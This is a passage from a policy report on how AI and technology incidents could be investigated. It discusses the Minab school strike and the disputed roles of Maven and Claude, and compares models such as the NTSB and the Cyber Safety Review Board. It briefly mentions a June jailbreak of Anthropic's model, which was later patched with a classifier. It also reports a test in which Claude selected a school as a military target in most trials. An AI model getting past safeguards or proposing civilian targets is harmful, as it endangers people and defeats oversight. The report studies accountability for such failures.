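Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. A later test gives some reason to doubt this. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that when the testing company Vals AI simulated target selection with Claude Opus 5.5, the model picked out a primary school in Iran for attack in about seven out of ten trials. The military was using an earlier version of Claude in February, so the result is not evidence of what happened at Minab. Air Force Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures don't help much either, because the school may have come from an existing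 list, in which case Maven did not need to recognise anything.

The two explanations could both be true. Analysts may have created the error years earlier, and Maven may have made staff less likely to catch it. Staff might have assumed that a target displayed in the system was up to date, or had so many targets to approve that nobody opened a recent image. Either would count as over-reliance on AI, even if the software worked as Palantir designed it.

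### What Palantir and Anthropic say

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. That could be true even if reliance on Maven contributed to the deaths, since software can work correctly and still display a wrong database entry. The claim is also a weak defence while the military holds the records that would contain any such evidence.

In June, Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that the strike was "a really terrible thing to happen" and that he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He said the military's use of Claude had not violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. The company's terms of use prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Complying with those terms does not establish whether Claude contributed to the strike, because a person who makes the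 final decision may base it on a summary that Claude wrote.

Others have been more definite. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the military used Claude extensively in Iran, but that Claude did not draw up target lists. The New York Times similarly reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, however, wrote that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If Amodei does not know what Claude did at Minab, the source close to his company was probably describing how the military generally uses the model. The Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny to Futurism that AI had a role in the strike.

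### How this differs from a dispute about a jailbreak

An investigator could settle much of the June dispute by running Amazon's prompts again on Fable and other models. Running Claude again on the Minab intelligence would show what the model tends to write about such a site, but not whether anyone read its output in February or whether they would have ordered the strike without it. To establish that AI helped cause the deaths, an investigator has to reconstruct what people saw and how they decided.

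The two cases also differ in who holds the evidence. In June, Anthropic and Amazon could each have published useful evidence without the government's help. At Minab, the user was the military, and Anthropic apparently can't see what military staff asked Claude or what it answered. An order to Anthropic to hand over its records might therefore produce very little.

Most definitions of an AI incident require that an AI system contributed to the harm, so calling the Minab strike an AI incident assumes that AI contributed, which is disputed. The OECD's automated monitor has already classified it as an AI incident. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) bases this classification on the claim that Maven "directly contributed" to the lethal strike. The entry includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but a researcher who counted incidents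 from the database would still be treating a disputed cause as established.

### The records that would decide it

The military holds nearly all of the relevant records, though Palantir may have technical documents that explain how to read Maven's logs.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The target's file, with every change since before 2019 | Who classified the site as military, who revalidated it, and how old their images were |
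| The analyst's note and any messages about it | Whether the people who maintained the target list ever saw the concern |
| The alerts about old intelligence, with the names of those who overrode them | Whether commanders knew that this particular target needed checking |
| Maven's log for the target | Whether the system proposed or ranked the site, or a person imported it from an existing list |
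| Questions to Claude, Grok or other language models about the site, with the answers | Whether a model summarised the intelligence, and whether it omitted or invented anything |
| The record of the last human review | Who approved the strike, how long they spent on it and what was on their screens |
| Interviews with the reviewers | Whether they trusted the software to have checked the target, and whether they felt free to object |

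Maven's log and the record of the last review matter most for the dispute about AI. If a person imported the school from the old list and the reviewers never consulted a model about it, AI contributed at most by speeding up the work. If Maven ranked the site highly and a reviewer approved it within seconds, the case against relying on the system is much stronger.

Some of these records may not exist. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. That month, a senior Central Command technologist said publicly that machine learning had helped identify the targets of the 85 strikes carried out that night. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used",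 then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. The second answer undermines the first, because the lack of any indication is weak evidence that AI wasn't used if nobody kept a record.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which manages much of Maven, has since created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label would help an investigator if it stayed attached when someone copied the information into a target file. It isn't publicly known whether it does.

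### The unpublished investigation

The military opened its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By July, a military command had had the file for months. Three sources told CNN that leaders had still not ordered a standard intelligence review that would help explain the error (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Egypt Independent, 2026). Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were calling for the findings to be published. Kaine gave Hegseth until August 14 to answer questions, including why the school had stayed on the list and what happens after an analyst reports a concern.

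According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would stay unpublished until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had still not released the findings as of November 26, O'Connor wrote.

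If advisers could delay the report for that reason, no binding rule seems to set a publication date. Military investigators generally report to the commander who appointed them, and officials decide separately what to release. Past practice has varied. The military published a redacted report about seven months after its 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. It did not admit a civilian death in the 2024 strikes on Iraq and Syria until a review published in summer 2025, which did not settle whether AI was involved.

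### A military investigating itself

The arrangement fails on independence. Hegseth controls whether the public sees the investigators' conclusions, although the investigators may well have come from outside the units that planned the strike, and the Jerusalem Post calls their investigation "independent". Hegseth had promised an "AI-first" military in January, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, had praised its AI tools in March for helping leaders decide faster. A finding that those tools contributed to the deaths of 120 children would embarrass both men. Hegseth was also fighting Anthropic in court, so any conclusion about Claude would invite suspicion.

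An internal investigation's great strength is its access to evidence, since its members can have the clearances to read target files and can order soldiers to answer questions. The delayed intelligence review shows that investigators may not use that access if their superiors don't want them to.

The military has people who understand Maven, so it could pass the test of technical competence, but it has rarely asked them this kind of question. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, says they have not examined the technology used in choosing targets. According to The New York Times, the Minab investigators did look at whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. That is an improvement, though outsiders cannot tell how thorough they were.

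No finding has been published, and no one has enforced a deadline. A US official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Uncertainty about whether the site was struck therefore cannot explain the long silence.

### Whether outsiders should review such strikes

Much of the case for outside review is that if the Pentagon keeps making avoidable targeting errors, it may not be learning enough from its own inquiries. The Pentagon itself investigated both the Kunduz strike, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points out that the United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". Crootof's title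 is also about responsibility, which is separate from cause. The Pentagon chose to use Maven and decided how carefully to check its results, so it would be responsible for the Minab strike even if AI had contributed to it.

Self-investigation is harder to defend when the conduct may have been criminal. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. According to Shrivastav, a UN inquiry said the strike may have amounted to a war crime. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), published in Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes that grave civilian harm should automatically trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting.

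Outside review could also test Central Command's response to Minab, which has been to tighten its procedures and use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. This may prevent another mistake if the main cause was old data that nobody compared with new images, but it could make things worse if the main cause was hurried staff trusting software. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Outsiders have tried to do some of this checking with public data. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied early use of the system in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

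There are serious arguments against having a civilian panel investigate. The war with Iran is still going on, and a target file can reveal informants, surveillance methods and which other sites the United States is watching. Service members may say less to an outsider whose report could support a prosecution. A civilian panel would also need months to learn how targeting works, and commanders who expected it to second-guess them might hesitate over legitimate strikes.

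The internal investigators also seem to have been fairly candid, since the findings that reached the press blame the military's own commanders and databases. If those leaks are representative, the investigation worked reasonably well and the failure came afterwards, when officials decided not to publish it. But the leakers chose what to pass on, and the leaks are least specific about AI.

These objections are stronger against a public inquiry than against a few outside reviewers with security clearances. Such reviewers could read the whole file and publish a short account. Civilian investigators already work with the armed forces on some aviation accidents. The reviewers could state whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether a language model summarised the intelligence on it, how old the images were and whether someone overrode an alert. Iran already knows where the school was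 and what hit it, so those answers would give it little military advantage.

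## Aviation accidents and the US National Transportation Safety Board

The Pentagon decides whether anyone outside it can read the investigation of the Minab strike. The US Army had no such control after one of its Black Hawk helicopters collided with an airliner near Washington on January 29, 2025, killing 67 people. By law, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian agency, leads the investigation of any accident that involves both military and civil aircraft. A year after the collision, it published findings highly critical of the Army and of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs US air traffic control.

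The board has about 400 staff and five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. Besides aviation, it covers railways, roads, shipping, pipelines and commercial spaceflight. Officials borrowed from its design when they set up a board to review major hacks, and several proposals for an AI incident board borrow from it too.

### Why Congress separated the investigator from the regulator

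In 1926 Congress told the Commerce Department to investigate air crashes, although the department also regulated aviation. The job passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940 and to the new NTSB in 1967. The NTSB was nominally independent, but it was part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, and it relied on the department for funding and administrative support.

Congress passed a law in 1974 that removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, effective in 1975. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency. Accident investigations often find that a rule was bad or that a regulator failed to enforce a good one, and an investigator inside the department would have had to report the failures of its own colleagues.

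CAISI's position in the Commerce Department is weaker than the board's was before 1975, because the board at least had its own Senate-confirmed members.

### How an investigation works

When the board learns of an accident, senior staff decide whether to send a team. At major accidents, one of the board's five members goes with the team and acts as spokesperson. If the event turns out to be a crime, the FBI or local police take the lead, as the NTSB's *The Investigative Process* explains.

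The team's first job is to secure the evidence. After the Washington collision, FBI divers helped collect evidence from the Potomac River, and the Navy helped raise the wreckage. The salvage crew pulled the helicopter out on February 6. The board's own laboratory reads the recorders. Its staff completed 529 readouts of recorders and other electronic devices in 2025.

The board is too small to employ an expert on every engine and cockpit, so under its party system it invites manufacturers, airlines, unions and agencies to lend specialists. A major case can involve more than 100 of them, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. The FAA is a party by law, and the board chooses the others. Under the conditions in the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties may send only people with useful technical knowledge, never lawyers or litigation staff, and those people report to the board while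 they work on the case. The Washington investigation had eleven parties, including the FAA, the Army, the helicopter's manufacturer and the unions for pilots and controllers.

The specialists work in groups, each under a chairman who writes a factual report. The parties in each group check its report for accuracy before the board puts it in a public docket. This check is probably the system's most useful feature for a disputed event, because a party will struggle to deny a fact that its own engineer has checked, though it can still argue about what the facts mean. In the June dispute, the two sides never had to agree on even a basic chronology.

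The parties take no part in the analysis, but each may submit its own proposed causes and recommendations, which also go in the docket. The docket for the Washington collision ran to more than 19,000 pages.

In some cases the board also holds a hearing, where witnesses testify under oath. The board can subpoena anyone who refuses to come. Parties may question the witnesses, but the NTSB allows no questions about fault or legal liability. The Washington hearing took 33 hours over three days in the summer of 2025.

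Staff then draft the report, and the members debate it in public and vote on the probable cause, the recommendations and any changes to the draft. The parties may watch but not speak. The members handled only 18 of the 1,436 reports the board adopted in 2025 and left the rest to senior staff.

The board's recommendations are voluntary. The transportation secretary must answer those sent to the department within 90 days, but may refuse them. The board says that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That is a high rate for voluntary recommendations, but it excludes those still open and counts a change to a manual the same as a new rule for every airliner. According to the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, the board made 40 recommendations after two airline crashes in 2001 and 2009, and closed 13 of those to the FAA as "unacceptable", meaning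 that the agency had taken no action.

### The rules that encourage candour

Parties to an air crash usually expect lawsuits, so they have reasons to say little. Federal law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. A manufacturer such as Sikorsky can therefore help investigators find a design flaw without giving the victims' lawyers an official finding to use against it in court.

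The protection covers only the board's conclusions, and courts may admit investigators' factual reports. Hearing testimony and many interviews are public, so an employee who admits a mistake to the board may well see the admission in the docket. The law gives more protection to cockpit recordings. The board may publish a transcript of the relevant parts but not the audio, and it replaces irrelevant words and expletives with symbols. Pilots accepted cockpit recorders partly because of limits like these.

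Parties also agree not to release information from an investigation before the board does. In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters details about the panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 that January. The board cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation and barred it from questioning witnesses at the hearing, but Boeing remained a party. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California for publishing its own account of how its Autopilot driving system was involved. Tesla said it had already decided to leave. Removal is a weak threat against a company that holds most of the data, since the investigators may lose more than the company.

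If the rule had applied in June 2026, Anthropic could not have published its comparison with other models while an investigation was under way, and officials who were parties could not have briefed reporters on what the jailbreak did. The drawback is that the public would have heard only from the board, which usually says little about causes in the first weeks of a case.

A party to an investigation, or anyone else with a direct interest in it, can petition the board to reconsider its findings, but must bring new evidence or show that a finding is mistaken. In 2014 the board rejected a petition from a group that disputed its finding that a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA flight 800 off Long Island in 1996. The board judges these petitions itself, so the process is better suited to correcting factual errors than to persuading people who distrust the board.

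### The collision near Washington

American Airlines flight 5342 was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south shortly before 9pm when a controller asked its pilots to land on a different runway, which meant circling to line up with it. The Black Hawk was flying down the Potomac on a published helicopter route during a pilot's annual test with night vision goggles. Its instructor told the controller twice that he had the airliner in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller approved. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

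Competing explanations for the collision appeared within a day or so. President Trump suggested that diversity hiring at the FAA was to blame. Others suspected a short-staffed tower, a helicopter flying too high or a crew that had ignored an instruction. Some of these explanations were partly right. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), goes through the evidence for each.

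The best example is an instruction the helicopter crew seemed to ignore. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the airliner. The tower's recording contains the whole instruction, but the helicopter's is missing the words "pass behind that" because one of the helicopter's pilots had pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked them. The crew had also missed the word "circling" in an earlier warning because of poor reception, so they probably didn't expect the airliner to cross their path. Someone with only the tower's recording could reasonably have concluded that the crew disobeyed.

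The helicopter was above the 200-foot limit for that part of the route. But the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how much error the standard allowed in their altimeters. ALPA's *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the pilots' union that took part in the investigation, says the crew probably saw an altitude reading about 100 feet too low. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying under the limit would keep them clear of airliners.

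Another dispute concerned ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their position ("Out") and can receive the positions of others ("In"). The Army helicopter had not been broadcasting. Investigators found its transponder switched on, but faulty settings from its installation had stopped the broadcast. The lack of a broadcast had looked damning for the Army because, as *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (McKenny, 2026) reported, the unit's procedures required crews not to broadcast on missions. Investigators also concluded that a broadcast would have made no difference that night, because the airliner had no equipment to receive it and it would not have improved the controller's information.

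Homendy (2026) gave Congress the board's full analysis of the tower in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The tower was below its target staffing level, but enough people were on duty for one controller to handle helicopters and another to handle airplanes. The supervisor had left the two jobs combined, so one controller had up to 12 aircraft to watch and exchanged 29 transmissions with them in the last two minutes before the collision. The board found that the controllers and both crews were properly qualified, which does not support Trump's suggestion.

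On January 27, 2026, the NTSB's members approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. They voted unanimously on the probable cause, according to The Air Current's *NTSB issues 50 safety recommendations to FAA, Pentagon and others*. They first cited the FAA, which had put the helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not reviewed it regularly and had not acted on warnings about collisions. They also cited the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the overloaded tower and the Army's failure to explain the altimeters.

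The findings about what happened are very convincing, since they rest on recordings and physical tests that the parties could check. The findings about what would have prevented the collision are a little less certain. In a simulation, ADS-B In would have given the airliner's pilots their first alert 59 seconds before impact. That would surely have helped, but pilots have to notice an alert to act on it. The helicopter's crew had tablets with an app that could have warned them 48 seconds before impact, but Army pilots rarely looked at the tablets when flying low on these routes and couldn't hear the alerts through their helmets.

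The board left liability to the courts, where the victims' families had sued. In December 2025, a month before the board voted, the Justice Department admitted that the government was liable.

### What Congress has done since

On March 11, 2025, long before its final report, the board urgently recommended closing part of the helicopter route when airliners were using the runways it crossed. Three days later, the FAA removed that part from its charts altogether.

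The recommendation to require ADS-B In has taken much longer. The board had wanted the technology for years. In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed a bill requiring it, the ROTOR Act, but the House rejected the bill in February 2026. JustHelicopters reported that Representative Sam Graves had argued the bill would burden private flyers.

House leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act. Four NTSB board members wrote to them that it fell short, and the NTSB (2026) published a comparison of the bill with its recommendations. The sponsors met with the board over several weeks and rewrote the bill. The board then said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new version would address its recommendations. The House passed it 396 to 10, according to AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026). The board could influence the bill this way because its recommendations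 were public and specific, so anyone could check whether the bill met them.

House and Senate negotiators announced a deal on the ROTOR Act on December 7, 2026. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that aircraft already required to broadcast their position would have to carry ADS-B In by the end of 2031, almost seven years after the collision. The deal would also stop the military from using its broadcast exemption on routine flights, even though the board had found that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the collision. Both chambers still had to vote on the final text.

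### EgyptAir 990

The Army and the FAA, as parts of the US government, had little choice about accepting the board's role. The board had a much harder time with EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 that left New York for Cairo on October 31, 1999 and dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. Because the plane crashed in international waters, Egypt, where it was registered, had the right to lead the investigation and delegated it to the NTSB.

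The recorders showed that a relief first officer was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disengaged and the nose went down. He said "I rely on God" several times. The captain came back, asked what was happening and tried to pull up. For part of the dive the two elevators, tail surfaces that normally move together, moved in opposite directions. American investigators thought the two men were moving the controls in opposite directions. Egyptian investigators suspected a mechanical fault in the right elevator and cited damaged parts in the wreckage.

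In 2002 the board concluded that the crash resulted from the relief first officer's control inputs, but said it had not determined why he made them. Egypt's Civil Aviation Authority concluded in its own report that he had not deliberately dived the aircraft and that a mechanical failure was a more likely explanation.

The board's case seems stronger, because it tested the failures Egypt had proposed and found that none matched the flight data. But Egypt had reasons to distrust the process. Two weeks after the crash, the board was ready to hand the case to the FBI as a suspected crime, but did not do so after Egyptian officials objected. Each government also had a company to protect, since Egypt owned the airline and Boeing was American. No international body had the authority to choose between the two reports.

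Publication didn't settle the disagreement between the American and Egyptian governments, but it lets outsiders check both sides' arguments against the same recorder data. If an American body investigated a Chinese AI model, or a Chinese body investigated Claude, the other government would probably respond much as Egypt did.

### The board and the five tests

The board is clearly independent of the FAA and the Army. Its reliance on outside experts is more open to criticism, and the Arnolt Center's *Fly By* questions its independence for that reason. Fewer than 100 investigators handle more than 1,200 aviation events a year, so they often depend on a manufacturer to explain its own product. The board reduces this risk by keeping the parties out of its analysis, but an investigator can still fail to ask about a weakness that only the manufacturer knows about.

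The board's independence from the president is now in more doubt. By law, the president may dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025, during the collision investigation, Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, who then sued. The White House gave no reason at the time. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials like Brown from dismissal. J. Todd Inman, who represented the board at the crash site, signed its letter to Congress in February 2026, but the latest annual report omits him from its list of members without explanation. The collision report shows that the remaining members were still willing to criticise federal agencies after Brown's dismissal. It is much less certain that they would contradict the White House about a decision the president had made himself, as officials say he did with the June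 order.

Inman also wrote that staff had worked to an "expedited timeline they were told to complete the report in", but did not say who had told them. The members voted two days before the first anniversary of the collision. Nothing in the report suggests that the investigators cut corners, but setting a deadline from outside is another way to put pressure on an investigator.

The board does very well on access to evidence and technical competence because it can issue subpoenas, has its own laboratories and borrows outside experts. It also publishes its evidence and reasoning in detail.

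The NTSB has no fixed deadline for its investigations. It aims to finish them within 12 to 24 months, and its annual report lists those that have taken longer than expected. It can issue urgent recommendations before an investigation ends, but the ones about the helicopter route still came 41 days after the collision, more than twice as long as the June order lasted.

### What does not carry over to AI

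Wreckage stays as it is once investigators have secured it, but a company can change a model on its own servers overnight without telling anyone. Because of the new classifier, anyone who tried Amazon's prompts on Fable after its return would have been testing a different system. An investigator would need the June version, including its safeguards and their settings, and only Anthropic could supply it. Regulators also specify in detail what an airliner's recorders must capture, while AI companies largely decide what to log and how long to keep it.

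A preserved model is better evidence than a wreck in one respect. Investigators can run an exact copy thousands of times, changing one thing at a time, whereas the NTSB had to simulate the collision.

An aviation investigator also rarely has to establish that something serious happened. The Alaska Airlines blowout is the nearest equivalent to the June jailbreak, since it caused only minor injuries and much of its importance lay in what could have happened. But its investigators had a hole in the aircraft and could show that four bolts were missing, whereas the parties in the jailbreak case disagreed about whether there had been a serious failure at all.

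The most important difference is that the board investigates accidents, not government orders. If the FAA grounded a fleet after a scare, the board might find out what had gone wrong with the aircraft, but it would not rule on whether the grounding was justified.

The board's administrative law judges come closer to doing that. They hear appeals from pilots, mechanics and airlines whose certificates the FAA has suspended or revoked. If the FAA makes such an order effective immediately, the holder has 48 hours to ask the board to decide whether there really is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. It received 68 emergency cases in 2025. On the same timetable, Anthropic would have known by about June 19 whether the order could stay in force while it appealed. But the judges can work that quickly partly because aviation regulations already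 set out what a pilot or an airline must do, and no comparable standard existed for jailbreaks.

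## Major hacks and the US Cyber Safety Review Board

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 to apply the NTSB's approach to major hacks. The board completed three reviews. The third, on the theft of US officials' email from Microsoft's cloud, is the closest precedent for an outside body checking a technology company's account of an incident. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, and nobody has replaced them.

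### How the board worked

President Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021, and Congress never passed a law establishing it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up through its *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022), which let the homeland security secretary extend the board every two years. The secretary delegated member appointments to the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps agencies and companies defend their networks.

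The board included both government officials and outside experts. Twelve members worked on the Microsoft review. Eight were officials from agencies including the NSA, the FBI and ONCD, and the other four came from a bank, a telecommunications company, a think tank and a security nonprofit. The outside experts served in a personal capacity and had to disclose their finances.

The board's members could not choose their own cases. According to CISA's FAQ *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign one, unless the government had set up a group to coordinate its response to an incident. The board also had no power to demand documents or testimony, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

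### The theft of officials' email

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into email accounts at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. They accessed the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how they did it.

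When someone signs in, Microsoft's system issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had somehow obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them make tokens themselves. The key should have stopped working by then, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But that year Microsoft stopped replacing keys of this type after a major outage linked to the process, and it had no alert for old keys that still worked. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it work for business and government accounts in Microsoft's email system too.

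The State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Few if any of the other victims had bought those logs. Microsoft could turn on the logs for a victim afterwards, but it had not collected the earlier data, so most victims could not see what the hackers had done.

### How Microsoft's explanation changed

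Customers couldn't tell whether the theft might happen again unless they knew how the hackers had obtained the key. On September 6, 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) reported that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump. A timing bug had allowed the key to end up in this file, which had then moved to a less protected network. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that network. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft, but called this "the most probable mechanism".

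The post presented only the last step as an inference. Readers had good reason to think that Microsoft had found the file with the key in it, and TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* reported the story that way. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz praised Microsoft's openness but wrote in *Storm-0558 Update* that the post "raises as many questions as it answers". They could not investigate their doubts much further because Microsoft held the evidence.

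When the board interviewed Microsoft in November 2023, the company said it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate. It had found no crash dump containing the key and had only worked out that one could have existed. The post was still online without a correction, and Microsoft told the board that it considered the errors "not material". When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that explaining its thinking would reveal privileged legal advice. It added a correction on March 12, 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report.

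Microsoft now says it has not found such a crash dump. Its "leading hypothesis" is still that an operational error let the key leave the secure system and that the hackers reached it through the engineer's account. The board found no evidence for this hypothesis, though it may be true.

Like Microsoft, the board never learned how the hackers got the key. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses without finding an answer, and it lacked the logs to settle the question. The board did establish that Microsoft's published explanation had no evidence for its central claim, and that Microsoft had known this for months. It did so without a laboratory or a subpoena. Its members asked Microsoft for the evidence and repeatedly asked when it would publish a correction, and Microsoft knew that they were about to publish a report.

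### Findings and recommendations

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It based these conclusions partly on a comparison with other cloud companies. Google, for example, told the board that it records tokens in a database wherever it can, so its systems can reject tokens that Google never issued. This is good evidence that better protection was practical in 2023. But the report's notes cite only the companies' own briefings for these practices, and Google, Amazon and Oracle all compete with Microsoft. The board seems to have tested Microsoft's account more thoroughly than theirs.

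The board's finding about Microsoft's culture required more judgement than its findings about keys and tokens. The board based it partly on a separate Russian intrusion into Microsoft that it had not investigated. Adam Shostack, a security author, nevertheless called the report a "well-earned rebuke" in *CSRB Report on Microsoft* and thought the board had given the company the benefit of the doubt.

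The report made 25 recommendations. It advised Microsoft's leaders to publish a plan with dates for improving security, and to consider putting security ahead of new features. It recommended that all cloud companies provide security logs at no extra charge and keep records of access to their most important keys for at least two years after a key expires. Companies should also admit what they don't know about an incident and promptly correct significant errors in their public statements, the report said. It recommended that CISA check each year which protections the major companies used and publish the results, including any refusal to answer.

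The board's recommendations were not binding. In written testimony to Congress, Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for every issue in the report (Smith 2024, *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*). At the hearing, he said that 16 of the recommendations applied to Microsoft and promised to carry out all of them (Miller 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*). He said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the company's security plan. Joyce, who had represented the NSA on the board and knew the case well, wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve (Joyce 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*), but the board itself never published a follow-up review.

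### Criticisms and proposed reforms

At the same hearing, Smith said it was "probably a mistake" to appoint people who work for competitors of a company under review. According to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024), he worried that members would use the board to "make hay out of others' mistakes". A member of the committee replied that anyone working for a competitor had stayed out of the Microsoft review. DHS had recused four members after checking for conflicts. Industrial Cyber's *DHS, CISA announce changes to Cyber Safety Review Board membership* identifies the board's usual deputy chair as Google vice president Heather Adkins, who was not among the twelve members who took part.

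The recusals address most of Smith's complaint about this report, but they don't eliminate conflicts of interest. MeriTalk reported that a later group of appointees included people from SentinelOne, a security company, and Paladin Capital, an investment firm. People in these businesses may have conflicts involving customers or investments as well as competitors. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), from a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, noted that firms hired to respond to hacks must consider their relationships with past and present clients. Each recusal also leaves the board with one fewer expert, which is a particular problem when it reviews a company as large as Microsoft, which competes with or supplies much of the industry.

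Officials can also have conflicts of interest. CISA and the FBI had both helped respond to the email theft, and an official from each worked on the review. As CISA describes them, the recusal rules mainly cover members' finances and their employers' products, so they would not clearly exclude an official whose own agency might have made a mistake.

Voluntary cooperation worked in this case. The board thanked Microsoft for its "full cooperation", and the company had an obvious reason to help, since it supplied about 85% of the federal government's productivity software. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, warned other companies that obstructing the board would lead Congress to consider giving it stronger powers. A company with few federal contracts might still have refused. The Biden administration supported a bill to let the board issue subpoenas, but only when a company would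 not cooperate. Only the members who were federal officials could have voted to issue one, so executives on the board could not have helped force a competitor to hand over its files.

The board's lack of control over its agenda mattered from the start. Biden's order had directed it to begin with SolarWinds, a Russian hacking campaign against federal agencies and companies. The White House and DHS instead had it study a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library. CISA defends the choice by pointing out that attackers were still exploiting the flaw at the end of 2023. But on the morning of Smith's hearing, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had ignored an employee's warnings about a different flaw, which the Russian hackers later used in the SolarWinds campaign. A SolarWinds review in 2022 might have uncovered those warnings two years earlier.

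The board lasted less than three years. DHS had proposed in 2023 that Congress put it into law. DFRLab favoured making it more permanent, arguing that only a body protected from "market tumult and government turnover" could take a long view. Herr (2024), an academic who testified to a Senate committee, urged patience, since the NTSB had taken about fifty years to reach its present form.

### The dismissal and its aftermath

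DHS dismissed the board's members at the start of President Trump's second term, while they were reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign against US telecommunications networks. DHS said it wanted to cut costs, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). Four Democratic senators later wrote that the review "was effectively terminated on January 20, 2025", but *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) dates the dismissal to January 21. The board never published an account of the intrusions.

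Some Republicans objected to more than the board's cost. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked DHS to examine the board's structure before bringing it back, because there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest". Garbarino overstated the problem, given the recusals, although DHS's own lawyers decided who had a conflict. His objection also supports redesigning the board rather than leaving it empty. DHS had still announced no new members by November 2026.

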